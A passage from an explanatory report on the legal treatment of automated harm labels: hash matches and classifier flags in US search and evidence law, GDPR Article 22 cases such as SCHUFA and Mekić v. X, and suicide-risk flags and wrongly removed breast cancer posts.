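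All the federal rulings on either side of the split concerned exact matches. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *Johnson* because Google's matches there may have been inexact. Google had sent nineteen reports covering about 220 video files, noting that no employee had viewed them. Pan (2026), in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*, explains that Google's video tool flags a file if any part of it matches part of a known abuse video. A flagged file could be identical to the known video, a slightly altered copy, or a long video that mixes abusive and innocent footage. Nobody had established which of these Johnson's files were. Pan knew of no court that had applied the private search rule to an inexact match, and declined to be the first to do so.

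Six months earlier, Wisconsin's court had arguably already treated an automated match as if a person had looked. According to *Brief in Opposition*, by the state's lawyers Kaul, Conway and Blimling, Snapchat found Gasper's 16-second video with PhotoDNA, which recognises altered copies by comparing pieces of files. NCMEC then matched the video to "visually similar files" that its staff had viewed. The majority nonetheless reasoned as though Snapchat and the police had examined identical information. The majority was also unclear about whether PhotoDNA's reliability mattered, since one passage in the opinion suggests that it might not and a footnote suggests that it might.

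The table compares an exact match and a near match with a new image that only a classifier has flagged.

| | Exact match | Near match | New image flagged by a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the result shows | The file is the same as one on the list | The file resembles a listed one or contains part of it | A model gave the image a score above the threshold |
| What a person saw before the report | Another copy of the file | A similar file | Nothing, unless an employee reviewed the image |
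| May police open it without a warrant? | Circuits disagree | D.C. Circuit left this open; Wisconsin allowed it for a PhotoDNA match | Only if an employee viewed it first, under the private search rule |
| Does it give probable cause to open the file? | Usually | Probably, with evidence that the tool is reliable | Depends on precision at that threshold |

An exact match proves that a file is identical to one on the list, and the listing indicates what the file contains. That is ample for probable cause, which requires much less than certainty. Devin's Digest (2026) quotes a federal appeal in which a man named Johnsen objected that officers had obtained a warrant for his property without viewing any of the suspect files on his computer. The judges answered that requiring officers to view the files first would amount to requiring certainty. The low standard for probable cause also weakens the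 complaint that a warrant requirement would cripple investigations. If a match is as reliable as prosecutors say, a judge should readily approve a warrant to open the file.

A near match proves less than an exact one, and how much less depends on the tool's settings. If someone has resized a listed photograph, the difference hardly matters. But if a two-hour video contains ten seconds of listed footage, an officer who plays all of it will see material that no employee has ever viewed. Even judges who accept exact matches should hesitate in that case, since the officer could learn something new. A report that stated the type of match, the degree of similarity and which part of the file matched would let a judge assess how much the match proves. Some evidence suggests that the tools are reliable enough for probable cause. The detective in *Gasper* testified that every PhotoDNA match he had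 received contained abuse material, though one officer's experience is not a measured error rate.

A classifier's score for a new image is only a prediction about content that no reviewer has seen. Google's practice of having an employee view such images therefore matters legally as well as for accuracy. The Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026) notes that in *Rauch Sharak*, an employee had viewed the flagged files before Google reported them. The officer who later opened them was looking at the same files. If a company skipped that review, the reasoning in *Brillhart* wouldn't help the police, because it depends on a human judgement at the first step. Newsom expressly left open whether a private search needs a human being.

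Whether a classifier's score amounts to probable cause depends on the classifier's precision. In the earlier example with one harmful post in 1,000, precision was only 8.7%, and a judge who knew that figure should want more evidence. At a precision of 90%, the label would very probably be enough. Courts have not turned "fair probability" into a percentage, but an officer seeking a warrant could at least state how often the classifier is right at the threshold the company used, since a judge can learn almost nothing from the flag alone.

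A new image may also raise legal questions that no classifier can resolve, such as how old a young-looking person is or whether the child exists. Even a correct label can therefore leave it uncertain whether the image is criminal. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated sexual images of minors. The trial judge had found the federal law unconstitutional as applied to that defendant, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The dismissal did not cover his charges of producing and distributing such images.

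### From the file to the house

Probable cause to search relates to a particular place, so a match may justify opening the file without justifying a search of someone's home. To search the home, police must also connect the upload to that address and have reason to expect evidence there.

In *United States v. Braun* (August 2026), prosecutors conceded that a CyberTip alone was not enough to justify searching the location of the internet address it named. But Microsoft and Google had sent four reports about uploads from one address, and one file was called "pedomom-and-son". The agent traced the address to Braun's house and stated that earlier reports from these sources had proved accurate. He had also found a 2015 police report in which a teacher said Braun's son had described his father chatting online with very young girls. The Seventh Circuit held that these facts together established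 probable cause, even without the agent's descriptions of the images. The judges treated the companies much as they would treat an informant with a good record.

In *Gasper*, Justice Crawford thought the police had broken the law by opening the video, but she thought the match and the subscriber's details were enough for a warrant to search the home. Her position would let police act on an automated label if a judge approved the search first.

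### Why the evidence usually survives

When police search unlawfully, the usual remedy is *suppression*, which bars prosecutors from using what the search found and evidence it led to. The Supreme Court treats suppression as a way to deter police misconduct. *United States v. Leon* (1984) established the *good-faith exception*, which lets prosecutors use evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. Courts have since extended the exception to other reasonable mistakes about the law.

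In *Johnson*, a detective opened three or four of the reported videos without a warrant. A prosecutor then told him that the law was unclear and that he should apply for one. He applied without mentioning what he had seen, but the magistrate judge refused to sign the warrant because he thought the detective didn't need one. The detective then opened the rest. The D.C. Circuit assumed that his first look had been illegal but still allowed the evidence because he had later relied in good faith on the judge's advice. Pan also applied the *independent-source doctrine*, which permits evidence that police obtain again by lawful means unconnected to the original violation.

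Defendants can therefore win the argument about hash matching and still lose the case. Lowers did, because evidence that the police discovered later remained admissible. Maher lost because the court applied the good-faith exception. All seven Wisconsin justices would have let prosecutors use the files from Gasper's phone, even though two of them thought the police had needed a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, however, overturned Wilson's conviction. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) reported that the trial judge in Braun's case found a violation and refused to apply the good-faith exception. The Seventh Circuit reversed that order on other grounds.

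Good faith should become harder to claim as the law becomes clearer. An officer in New York could plausibly have misunderstood the rule before *Maher*, but can hardly do so now. But when judges decide a case on good faith without deciding whether police need a warrant, the law stays unclear and the next officer can make the same claim.

The Supreme Court had not resolved the split by early December 2026. Gasper's lawyers, Riedel and Owens, asked it to take up both the private search question and good faith in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. Wisconsin's lawyers replied that the case wasn't final, because Gasper had not yet been tried, and that a win for him wouldn't keep the files from his phone out of evidence. The Court scheduled the petition for its 28 September conference, according to the docket for No. 25-1191, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v.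 Wisconsin* (2026). The case is not among the grants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) of 5 October or those announced on 13 October. That suggests the justices turned it down or put it off, and in either case the regional rules remain in force.

### What a label is worth at trial

A label that was enough to justify a search counts for much less at trial, where prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. By then they usually have the file, so jurors can see what it shows instead of relying on the label. Prosecutors may find it harder to prove who put the file where it was found.

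Brillhart said that his roommate, who had been convicted of possessing child pornography, had framed him. A hash match could not disprove this, but prosecutors also had a memory card from a phone in Brillhart's bedroom. The card held 40 videos and 60 images, along with selfies of Brillhart. Six of the images matched files sent from one of his email accounts. The jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions but sent the case back for a new sentence.

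Evidence law also treats a CyberTip's hash match differently from its classification of the image. A machine produces the match, and US hearsay rules cover only statements by people. Courts already accept hashes for a narrower purpose, letting a qualified person certify that a copy of a file is genuine by comparing hashes. The classification "child pornography" began as a person's judgement, so if prosecutors offer it as proof of what an image shows, the defendant may be entitled to question a witness about it. In *United States v. Cameron* (2012), the First Circuit overturned some convictions because prosecutors had introduced Yahoo's reports of suspected abuse images without giving the defendant a chance to cross-examine the people behind them.

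A classifier's score fits awkwardly into this scheme because no person made the statement, so there is nobody to cross-examine, yet the score resembles an expert's opinion. A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would address this gap by applying Rule 702's standard for experts to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party offering the evidence would have to show that the output was based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the facts. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

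An exact hash match would probably meet that standard easily because people understand the method well. A classifier's score would be harder to defend, since its makers might have to show that they tested the same version that flagged the file, on images like the one in the case and at the threshold the company used. A company that had kept no records of this would, and should, struggle to get the score admitted.

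Rule 707 is still a proposal. The federal judiciary published it for comment in August 2025 and closed the comment period in February 2026. The Supreme Court must send amendments to the evidence rules to Congress by 1 May for them to take effect on 1 December of that year, so Rule 707 cannot take effect before December 2027, if the judiciary adopts it.

Rule 707 would also not apply at the stages where automated labels have the most effect. The federal evidence rules, apart from those on privilege, don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a search warrant, and many defendants never go to trial. Blocker pleaded guilty while reserving his right to challenge the search. In a case like his, the warrant application or the suppression hearing may be the only time anyone tests the label, and the judge can ask for error rates then without waiting for Rule 707.

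## When a label legally counts as a decision about a person

US search law protects people from the police, so it does little for a user whose only loss is an account. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, such a user can instead argue that the label was a decision about them and that software should not have made it alone.

### What Article 22 forbids

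Article 22 limits when companies and public bodies may make decisions "based solely on automated processing". It applies only if the decision has legal effects for a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The law doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU (2023), reads the provision as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to claim. A company may leave a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and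 contest the decision. The Court expects any law that authorises automated decisions to guarantee the same.

Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, which a suicide-risk flag or a terrorism label may well involve. The preamble also says that such decisions should not concern a child, which is difficult for services with millions of teenage users.

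None of the exceptions fits content moderation well. A platform can argue that it needs automation to enforce its terms across billions of posts, but that supports hiding a post immediately more strongly than closing an account without human review. The DSA requires platforms to tell users when software was involved in a moderation decision, which presupposes that platforms use automation but doesn't amount to authorising it. Clicking "I agree" on the terms of service is hardly explicit consent to automated decisions.

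### How a score became a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only passed on information and its clients made the decisions.

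The Court rejected that last defence. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for the effect, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

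The judges were worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency, and the bank would have to explain the decision but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The result depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If lenders had treated the score as one consideration among several, the same calculation might not have counted as a decision. The Court did not hold that SCHUFA's scoring was illegal, but left the German court to determine whether a national law validly authorised it. The German court seriously doubted that one did.

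### From credit scores to harm labels

Suppose a vendor scores accounts for the likelihood that their owners are grooming children, and a dating service closes every account that scores above 0.9. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the vendor has made a decision about each person whose account is closed. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* (Boardman and Lölfing) concludes that the credit agency must comply with Article 22. By analogy, the vendor would have to comply here. If the dating service used the score only to choose which accounts its staff examined first, the score would not count as a decision by the vendor.

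The reasoning also applies to labels that one platform passes to another. If a platform's software bans someone for "child exploitation" and other services close that person's accounts based on that label, the label has the same role as the credit score. If an employee had properly reviewed the original ban, the label would not be solely automated, but the other services could still violate Article 22 by closing accounts without their own human review.

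The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker where the vendor doesn't control the data. SCHUFA kept its own files and chose its own method, but many moderation vendors process posts on a platform's instructions, and the GDPR then generally holds the platform responsible. The maker of a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard may never handle a user's data. The gap in legal protection that worried the Court can then reappear, because the platform has to explain the output of a model it didn't build.

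A credit score is also about a person, whereas most harm labels are about content. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general and a label on a post can lead directly to a penalty for its author. But an entry on a hash list concerns a picture, and whoever adds it knows nothing about the people who may later upload a copy, so it is hard to call the listing a decision about them. The later match and the platform's response are more plausibly decisions about the uploader.

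Customers can also differ in how much they rely on a score. A vendor might sell the same score to one platform that deletes everything above a threshold and to another that has people check each case. The score would count as a decision only for the first platform's users, and the vendor might not know how each platform used it. A vendor that wanted to stay outside Article 22 could require its customers to review flagged accounts, though that would help little if they ignored the requirement.

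Many labels also have effects too small to count. A court in Ghent ruled against Meta over a *shadow ban*, a restriction that makes an account harder to find, imposed without telling its owner. The court treated the shadow ban as a decision under Article 22 but held that the removal of individual posts did not affect the user significantly, according to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*. IRIS Merlin reports that the court tied its judgment to the facts of the case, including that Meta had restricted the user's personal accounts but not the paid advertising accounts.

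### *Mekić v. X*

The most detailed ruling so far on a harm label under Article 22 concerns a post about scanning for child abuse material. On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch journalist and doctoral researcher, shared a news article about criticism of an EU plan to detect such material. His post quoted a remark that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find relatively few criminals, and it contained the word *kinderporno*, Dutch for child pornography. X, formerly Twitter, used software that flagged the post as a possible breach of its policy on child sexual exploitation.

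X then restricted the whole account. Mekić's posts vanished from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him, and X stopped suggesting his name when users began to type it. He learned of this only because other users told him they couldn't find him. On 13 October he asked X for the data behind the restriction. Three days later, someone at X reviewed the case, found that the restriction was wrong and lifted it, again without telling him. In November, X first replied to his data request by referring him to its privacy policy. X didn't identify the post until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

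In the data protection case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held on 4 July that the restriction met the conditions of Article 22. X had argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the system's parameters. The judge rejected this because nobody had intervened in the decision to restrict this particular account. The same reasoning could apply to hash matches. People vet the images on a list, but they do so before the match and without knowing anything about the user's case. A platform could answer that those people had at least judged the same image, whereas nobody had judged Mekić's post.

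In assessing the effects on Mekić, the judge noted that he used the account professionally, so losing reach affected his work. The judge also considered what might have followed if X had reported him to NCMEC, including trouble entering the United States. The second reason is less convincing, because X denied making a report and the judge found no adequate evidence of one. But the first reason, the loss of professional reach, may not help someone who uses an account only to talk to friends.

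The court accepted that X has a responsibility to keep harmful material off the platform and could limit an account while it investigated. It faulted X for failing to tell Mekić about the restriction at the time so he could object, and for answering his request late and incompletely. The judge gave X a month to supply the missing information, including any reputation scores and labels and the records in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. The penalty for delay was €4,000 a day. The court didn't say which exception in Article 22, if any, allowed X to restrict accounts automatically, so its ruling leaves open whether the practice is lawful.

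Mekić had also brought a small claim as a paying subscriber, and another judge at the Amsterdam District Court (2024) decided it the next day. X's terms let it stop the paid service at any time and for any reason. The judge held that this term was unfair to consumers and that X had broken the contract. Preventing the spread of child abuse material could justify a restriction, but this post contained none. Mekić won the $1.87 he had asked for.

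The judge also found that X's messages to Mekić did not meet the requirements for an explanation in Article 17 of the DSA. X argued that the article covers restrictions on specific information, whereas it had restricted an account. The judge replied that hiding an account also hides its posts, and that the platform's size did not excuse it from sending notices. But the judge declined to formally declare the breach, because by then Mekić knew why X had restricted him. Golunova (2024) writes in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court declared violations of the DSA, but the only declaration in the order concerns the contract. The judge did order X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, as Article 12 requires, or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

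### How much a company must explain

Pinsent Masons reports that X supplied some of the data in August 2024 but blacked out large parts of the Guano notes as trade secrets. While that dispute continued, the CJEU ruled on a similar refusal to disclose information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision.

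Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that a company must describe the procedure and principles it applied. It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that if the company claims the description would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

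That kind of explanation would suit many harm labels. X could have told Mekić that its system reacted to particular words and that the post would have passed without them. A large classifier's score may not depend on any single word, but a company could still change parts of a post and report how the score changed, much as Yue did by replacing "you" with "they". For a hash match, the useful facts would be which list the file matched, whether the match was exact and who classified the original.

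The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on X's redactions on 14 April 2026. By then Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the unredacted notes and rejected most of X's objections one by one. For example, X had not shown how telling this user about labels for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content would help anyone evade its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, since the times might show bot operators how quickly its defences respond. It left the daily penalty of €4,000 in place.

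The ruling gives users a way to find out what labels a platform has attached to them, but perhaps not why. Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, in their expert opinion on the dispute, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, observe that X's notes record the results of moderation but not the logic behind it. The Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), played down the ruling's novelty, telling parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* that it applied the existing right of access to one set of facts. Even with that right, a specialist in automated decisions took two and a half years to find out what was behind a five-day restriction.

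### The UK and EU reforms

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. A company may now generally leave significant decisions to software without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old approach largely survives for decisions based on sensitive data. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it.

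X would probably still have been at fault under the UK rules, because it told Mekić nothing. But another platform that restricted an account automatically and promptly told the user so would have a much easier defence in a UK court than in a Dutch one. UK courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, so a vendor's score is less certain to count as a decision there.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The three exceptions would remain, but Article 22 would set out when automated decisions are allowed instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help platforms, since a person could in theory make almost any moderation decision.

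The EU's data protection board and supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) said the changes needed clarifying to be "meaningful and legally sound" and wanted the law to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Member states seem to have had doubts too. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, dropped the change to Article 22.

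In June 2026 the Council and the European Parliament had not begun negotiating the GDPR amendments, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The Parliament did not expect an impact study until October. On that timetable, the existing Article 22 still applied in late 2026, and the proposed change might never become law.

Supporters of looser rules can point to speed and scale. A live video of an attack may spread widely before anyone reviews it, and a platform that fears breaking the law might wait too long to act. A strict ban may also encourage companies to add an employee who approves whatever the software suggests, which costs money without protecting anyone. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the package more broadly, arguing that the Council's version leaves more of the law's meaning to the regulators whose strict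 readings had made reform necessary.

Opponents, including EDRi, regard Article 22 as one of the GDPR's main protections against harmful automated decisions. The UK's safeguards mostly depend on the affected person acting, and many people won't. Suppose software restricts 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the wronged users asks for a review and every review is correct, 100 get their accounts back, leaving 900 wrongly restricted. Reviewing every case beforehand could spare all 1,000, but would take 10,000 reviews and delay action against the 9,000 accounts that deserved it.

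The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake does before someone corrects it. For a few days' loss of reach, immediate notice and a quick review on request seem adequate, and the Amsterdam court accepted that X could act first. Permanent loss of an account, or a label that other companies will act on, is much harder to undo, which justifies having a person review the case first. The UK act makes no such distinction among significant decisions unless they involve sensitive data, though ministers can add safeguards by regulation.

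## Health labels: suicide-risk flags and medical content marked as harmful

Software can flag a person as possibly suicidal, psychotic or self-harming, a judgment about their state of mind that a clinician would normally make by talking to them. It can also mark health information as harmful, usually under a rule about nudity, drugs or misinformation. These labels on health information are often wrong because the software misses the purpose of the post.

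### How chatbots and schools look for suicide risk

OpenAI's systems scan ChatGPT conversations for signs of self-harm. The mildest response is a helpline number in the chatbot's reply. Since May 2026, adult users can also name a friend or relative for the company to alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). When the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of "specially trained people" then reviews the case, ideally within an hour, and decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI does not say that they are clinicians. The alert says that self-harm came up in a worrying way but does not include anything the user wrote. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts.

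Some platforms contact emergency services about users who may be at risk of suicide. Facebook expanded its automated detection of suicidal posts in 2017 and said that in one month this had led to more than 100 welfare checks, in which police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

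Many US schools monitor what students write on school accounts and devices. Gaggle, one monitoring company, tracks about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts, according to Fortune (2025). Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that Gaggle's alerts go to school officials and sometimes to the police.

### What the published numbers measure

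In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates that the first group includes more than a million people a week.

These figures are estimates based on what people write, and OpenAI did not check them against anyone's medical history. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that they could change materially as its methods improve. It also says the system must tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, because real cases are rare. The post gives no figure for precision or recall, so nobody outside the company can tell how many flagged users were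 in danger or how many users in danger the system missed.

OpenAI's post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT had replied well, not whether the user was suicidal. The post also reports a 65% to 80% fall in unsatisfactory replies. This too measures the chatbot's behaviour, which could improve without OpenAI getting better at identifying people in distress.

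OpenAI has since said more about its procedures than its accuracy. The Trusted Contact announcement contains no error rate, and a spokesperson told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

The best public figures on false alarms come from schools. Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials dismissed almost two-thirds as non-issues, and over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Lurye obtained the data through a public records request because suppliers generally don't publish such figures. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

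Not all of the remaining third or so of the alerts were emergencies. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Fifty such threats in those ten months would be about 4% of the alerts. The data also can't show how many students in crisis wrote nothing that Gaggle picked up.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. The figure doesn't measure how often doctors then found that the student had been in danger.

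### A flag beside a diagnosis

A suicide-risk flag could mean that someone wrote about suicide, that they are considering it, or that they are likely to attempt it. Software can detect the first fairly well, but judging the other two requires information that a conversation may not contain. The user may be writing a novel or asking how to help a friend. Similarly, someone who appears psychotic may be drunk, severely sleep-deprived or physically ill. A doctor would try to rule out these causes before diagnosing a psychiatric disorder.

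| | Clinical assessment | Automated flag |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | A clinician asks questions, observes the person and can order tests | Software scores what the person typed |
| History | Medical records, past attempts, medication, often the family's account | Earlier messages on the same service, if the system uses them |
| Consent | The patient normally agrees; emergency laws allow exceptions | Often only acceptance of terms or a school's policy; Trusted Contact is opt-in |
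| Who answers for it | A named professional who can lose their licence | A company or school, through staff the user may never meet |
| Validation | Researchers can compare assessments with what later happened to patients | Companies mostly test against people's labels of the same text |

OpenAI's newer systems have narrowed the gap in history by writing "safety summaries" that carry relevant context from one conversation to another. OpenAI says psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should use it. The summaries provide more information for deciding whether to flag someone, but advising on a system's design is different from examining the person it flags.

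Defenders of automated flags can reply that clinicians aren't good at predicting suicide either. The psychologist Joseph Franklin and colleagues reviewed 365 studies in 2017 and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Under England's clinical guideline on self-harm, staff should not use risk scales to predict suicide. If prediction were the only purpose of an assessment, software might well do it better than clinicians.

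The guideline tells staff to find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe. A clinician who can't predict whether a patient will attempt suicide can still treat their depression, help remove dangerous items from the home and arrange to see them the next week. A flag provides none of this help unless somebody acts on it. It can reasonably lead to an assessment but can't replace one. If a school or employer records a student or worker as "suicidal" because of a flag, it is recording a medical conclusion that nobody has reached.

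### When to act on an unconfirmed flag

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend before she died by suicide, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In a case like hers, the service may hold the only warning, and waiting for a diagnosis can be fatal. Detection can miss such warnings too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that harmful content has got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

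How sure a service needs to be before acting on a flag depends on the action. Let *c* be the harm of acting when nothing is wrong and *m* the harm of failing to act in a real crisis. If acting would prevent the harm *m*, it is worthwhile when the probability that the flag is right exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*). For example, if a missed crisis is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary helpline message, a flag that is right once in 500 times is enough to justify sending the message.

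Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a missed crisis is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary police visit. The flag then has to be right more than 9% of the time to justify a visit, or about 17% if the visit would help in only half of real crises. If 4% of alerts were emergencies, a police visit would not be justified in either case, but a quiet talk with a school counsellor easily could be.

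The harms on the *c* side are real. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic and of no help to their mental health. In an account carried by Newsday (2025), an LGBTQ+ advocate said a self-harm alert in Durham, North Carolina, led to a student being outed to their family. People who learn of such cases may stop writing about how they feel, and the software would then miss them. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, says the alerts are meant for stepping in before a problem reaches the police, but the company can't make every school use them that way.

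Follow-up is another weakness. A Trusted Contact receives a link to expert guidance, but may be asleep, abroad or contributing to the user's distress. The feature also works only for people who set it up in advance. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee had never been told about it, and when a colleague asked ChatGPT, the chatbot first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that a chatbot can help someone work out whom to contact the way a trained clinician does, especially since many suicidal people believe they are a burden. She still sees the feature as another chance to connect them with someone.

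Trusted Contact is one of the better designs for acting on weak evidence. The user chooses the contact in advance and gets a warning, a person reviews the flag, and the alert discloses little. A police visit, which has none of these features by default, makes sense when someone appears to be in immediate danger and no gentler option is likely to reach them in time.

### Whether regulators treat the tools as medical devices

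In the United States and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it. US law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the EU's definition also includes monitoring and prediction. EU law excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. OpenAI says Trusted Contact does not replace professional care. Lightspeed, which sells a rival to Gaggle, presents its product as a way for understaffed schools to spot early warning signs.

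Regulators do not appear to have treated either chatbot flags or school alerts as medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any generative AI product for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025. A company that sold the same detector to hospitals to decide which patients to see first would probably need to show that it worked. A school can act on the detector's alerts without that evidence, even though a student may be hospitalised as a result.

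A California consumer-safety law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show how often the systems respond, but not how many referrals were needed.

Full medical regulation would produce better evidence, but some companies might switch off detection rather than pay for trials. A narrower rule seems preferable. Services could send helpline messages freely, but if their flags led to police visits or involuntary examinations, they would have to publish error rates and outcomes.

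### Breast cancer posts labelled as nudity

Labelling health information as harmful can keep people from learning something they need. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer campaign. The image contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post after failing to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top.

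Facebook's rules expressly allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness, though Instagram's shorter guidelines didn't mention this exception. The company restored the image in December, after the Oversight Board had taken the case and the campaign was over. Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case and that it didn't matter whether software or a person had made the mistake. The Board rejected the first argument and devoted much of its decision to automation. In *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, it held that removing posts by software alone, without adequate safeguards, is a disproportionate way to enforce a rule on adult nudity. The Board accepted that child abuse material and intimate images shared without consent may need faster automatic removal.

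The Oversight Board asked for better recognition of text in images, appeals to a human reviewer and regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals. Facebook's parent company, now Meta, improved the text recognition in July 2021. In one 30-day period in 2023, human reviewers received 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*. Meta declined to guarantee human review of nudity appeals. It said reviewers already handled most of them, except when it lacked capacity.

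The mistakes continued in October and November 2024, when 15 users in 11 countries lost posts about breast cancer, including drawings of symptoms and photographs of mastectomy scars. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) reports that Meta restored all 15 only after the Board pointed them out. The Board thought that guaranteed human appeals would help and found that Meta had never properly addressed its request for audits. An audit would measure how often such posts are removed, which 15 selected cases can't show.

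In October 2026 the UK charity Breast Cancer Now again found its posts deleted or hidden behind a "sensitive content" screen. In its open letter to Meta, *ADD YOUR NAME*, the charity accepts the nudity policy but objects to how Meta enforces it. A screen is milder than deletion, but it can still deter people from viewing a diagram they would have glanced at while scrolling. Meta could exempt established health charities from automatic removal every October, though this would not help a patient who posts a picture of her own scar.

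Human reviewers also make these mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Protect Speech During Awareness-Raising Events* describes another two cases, in which reviewers removed awareness-raising posts under Meta's policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. One reviewer could see only the third image of the post. Meta upheld both removals on appeal and reversed them once the Board took the cases.

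### Health information mistaken for drug sales

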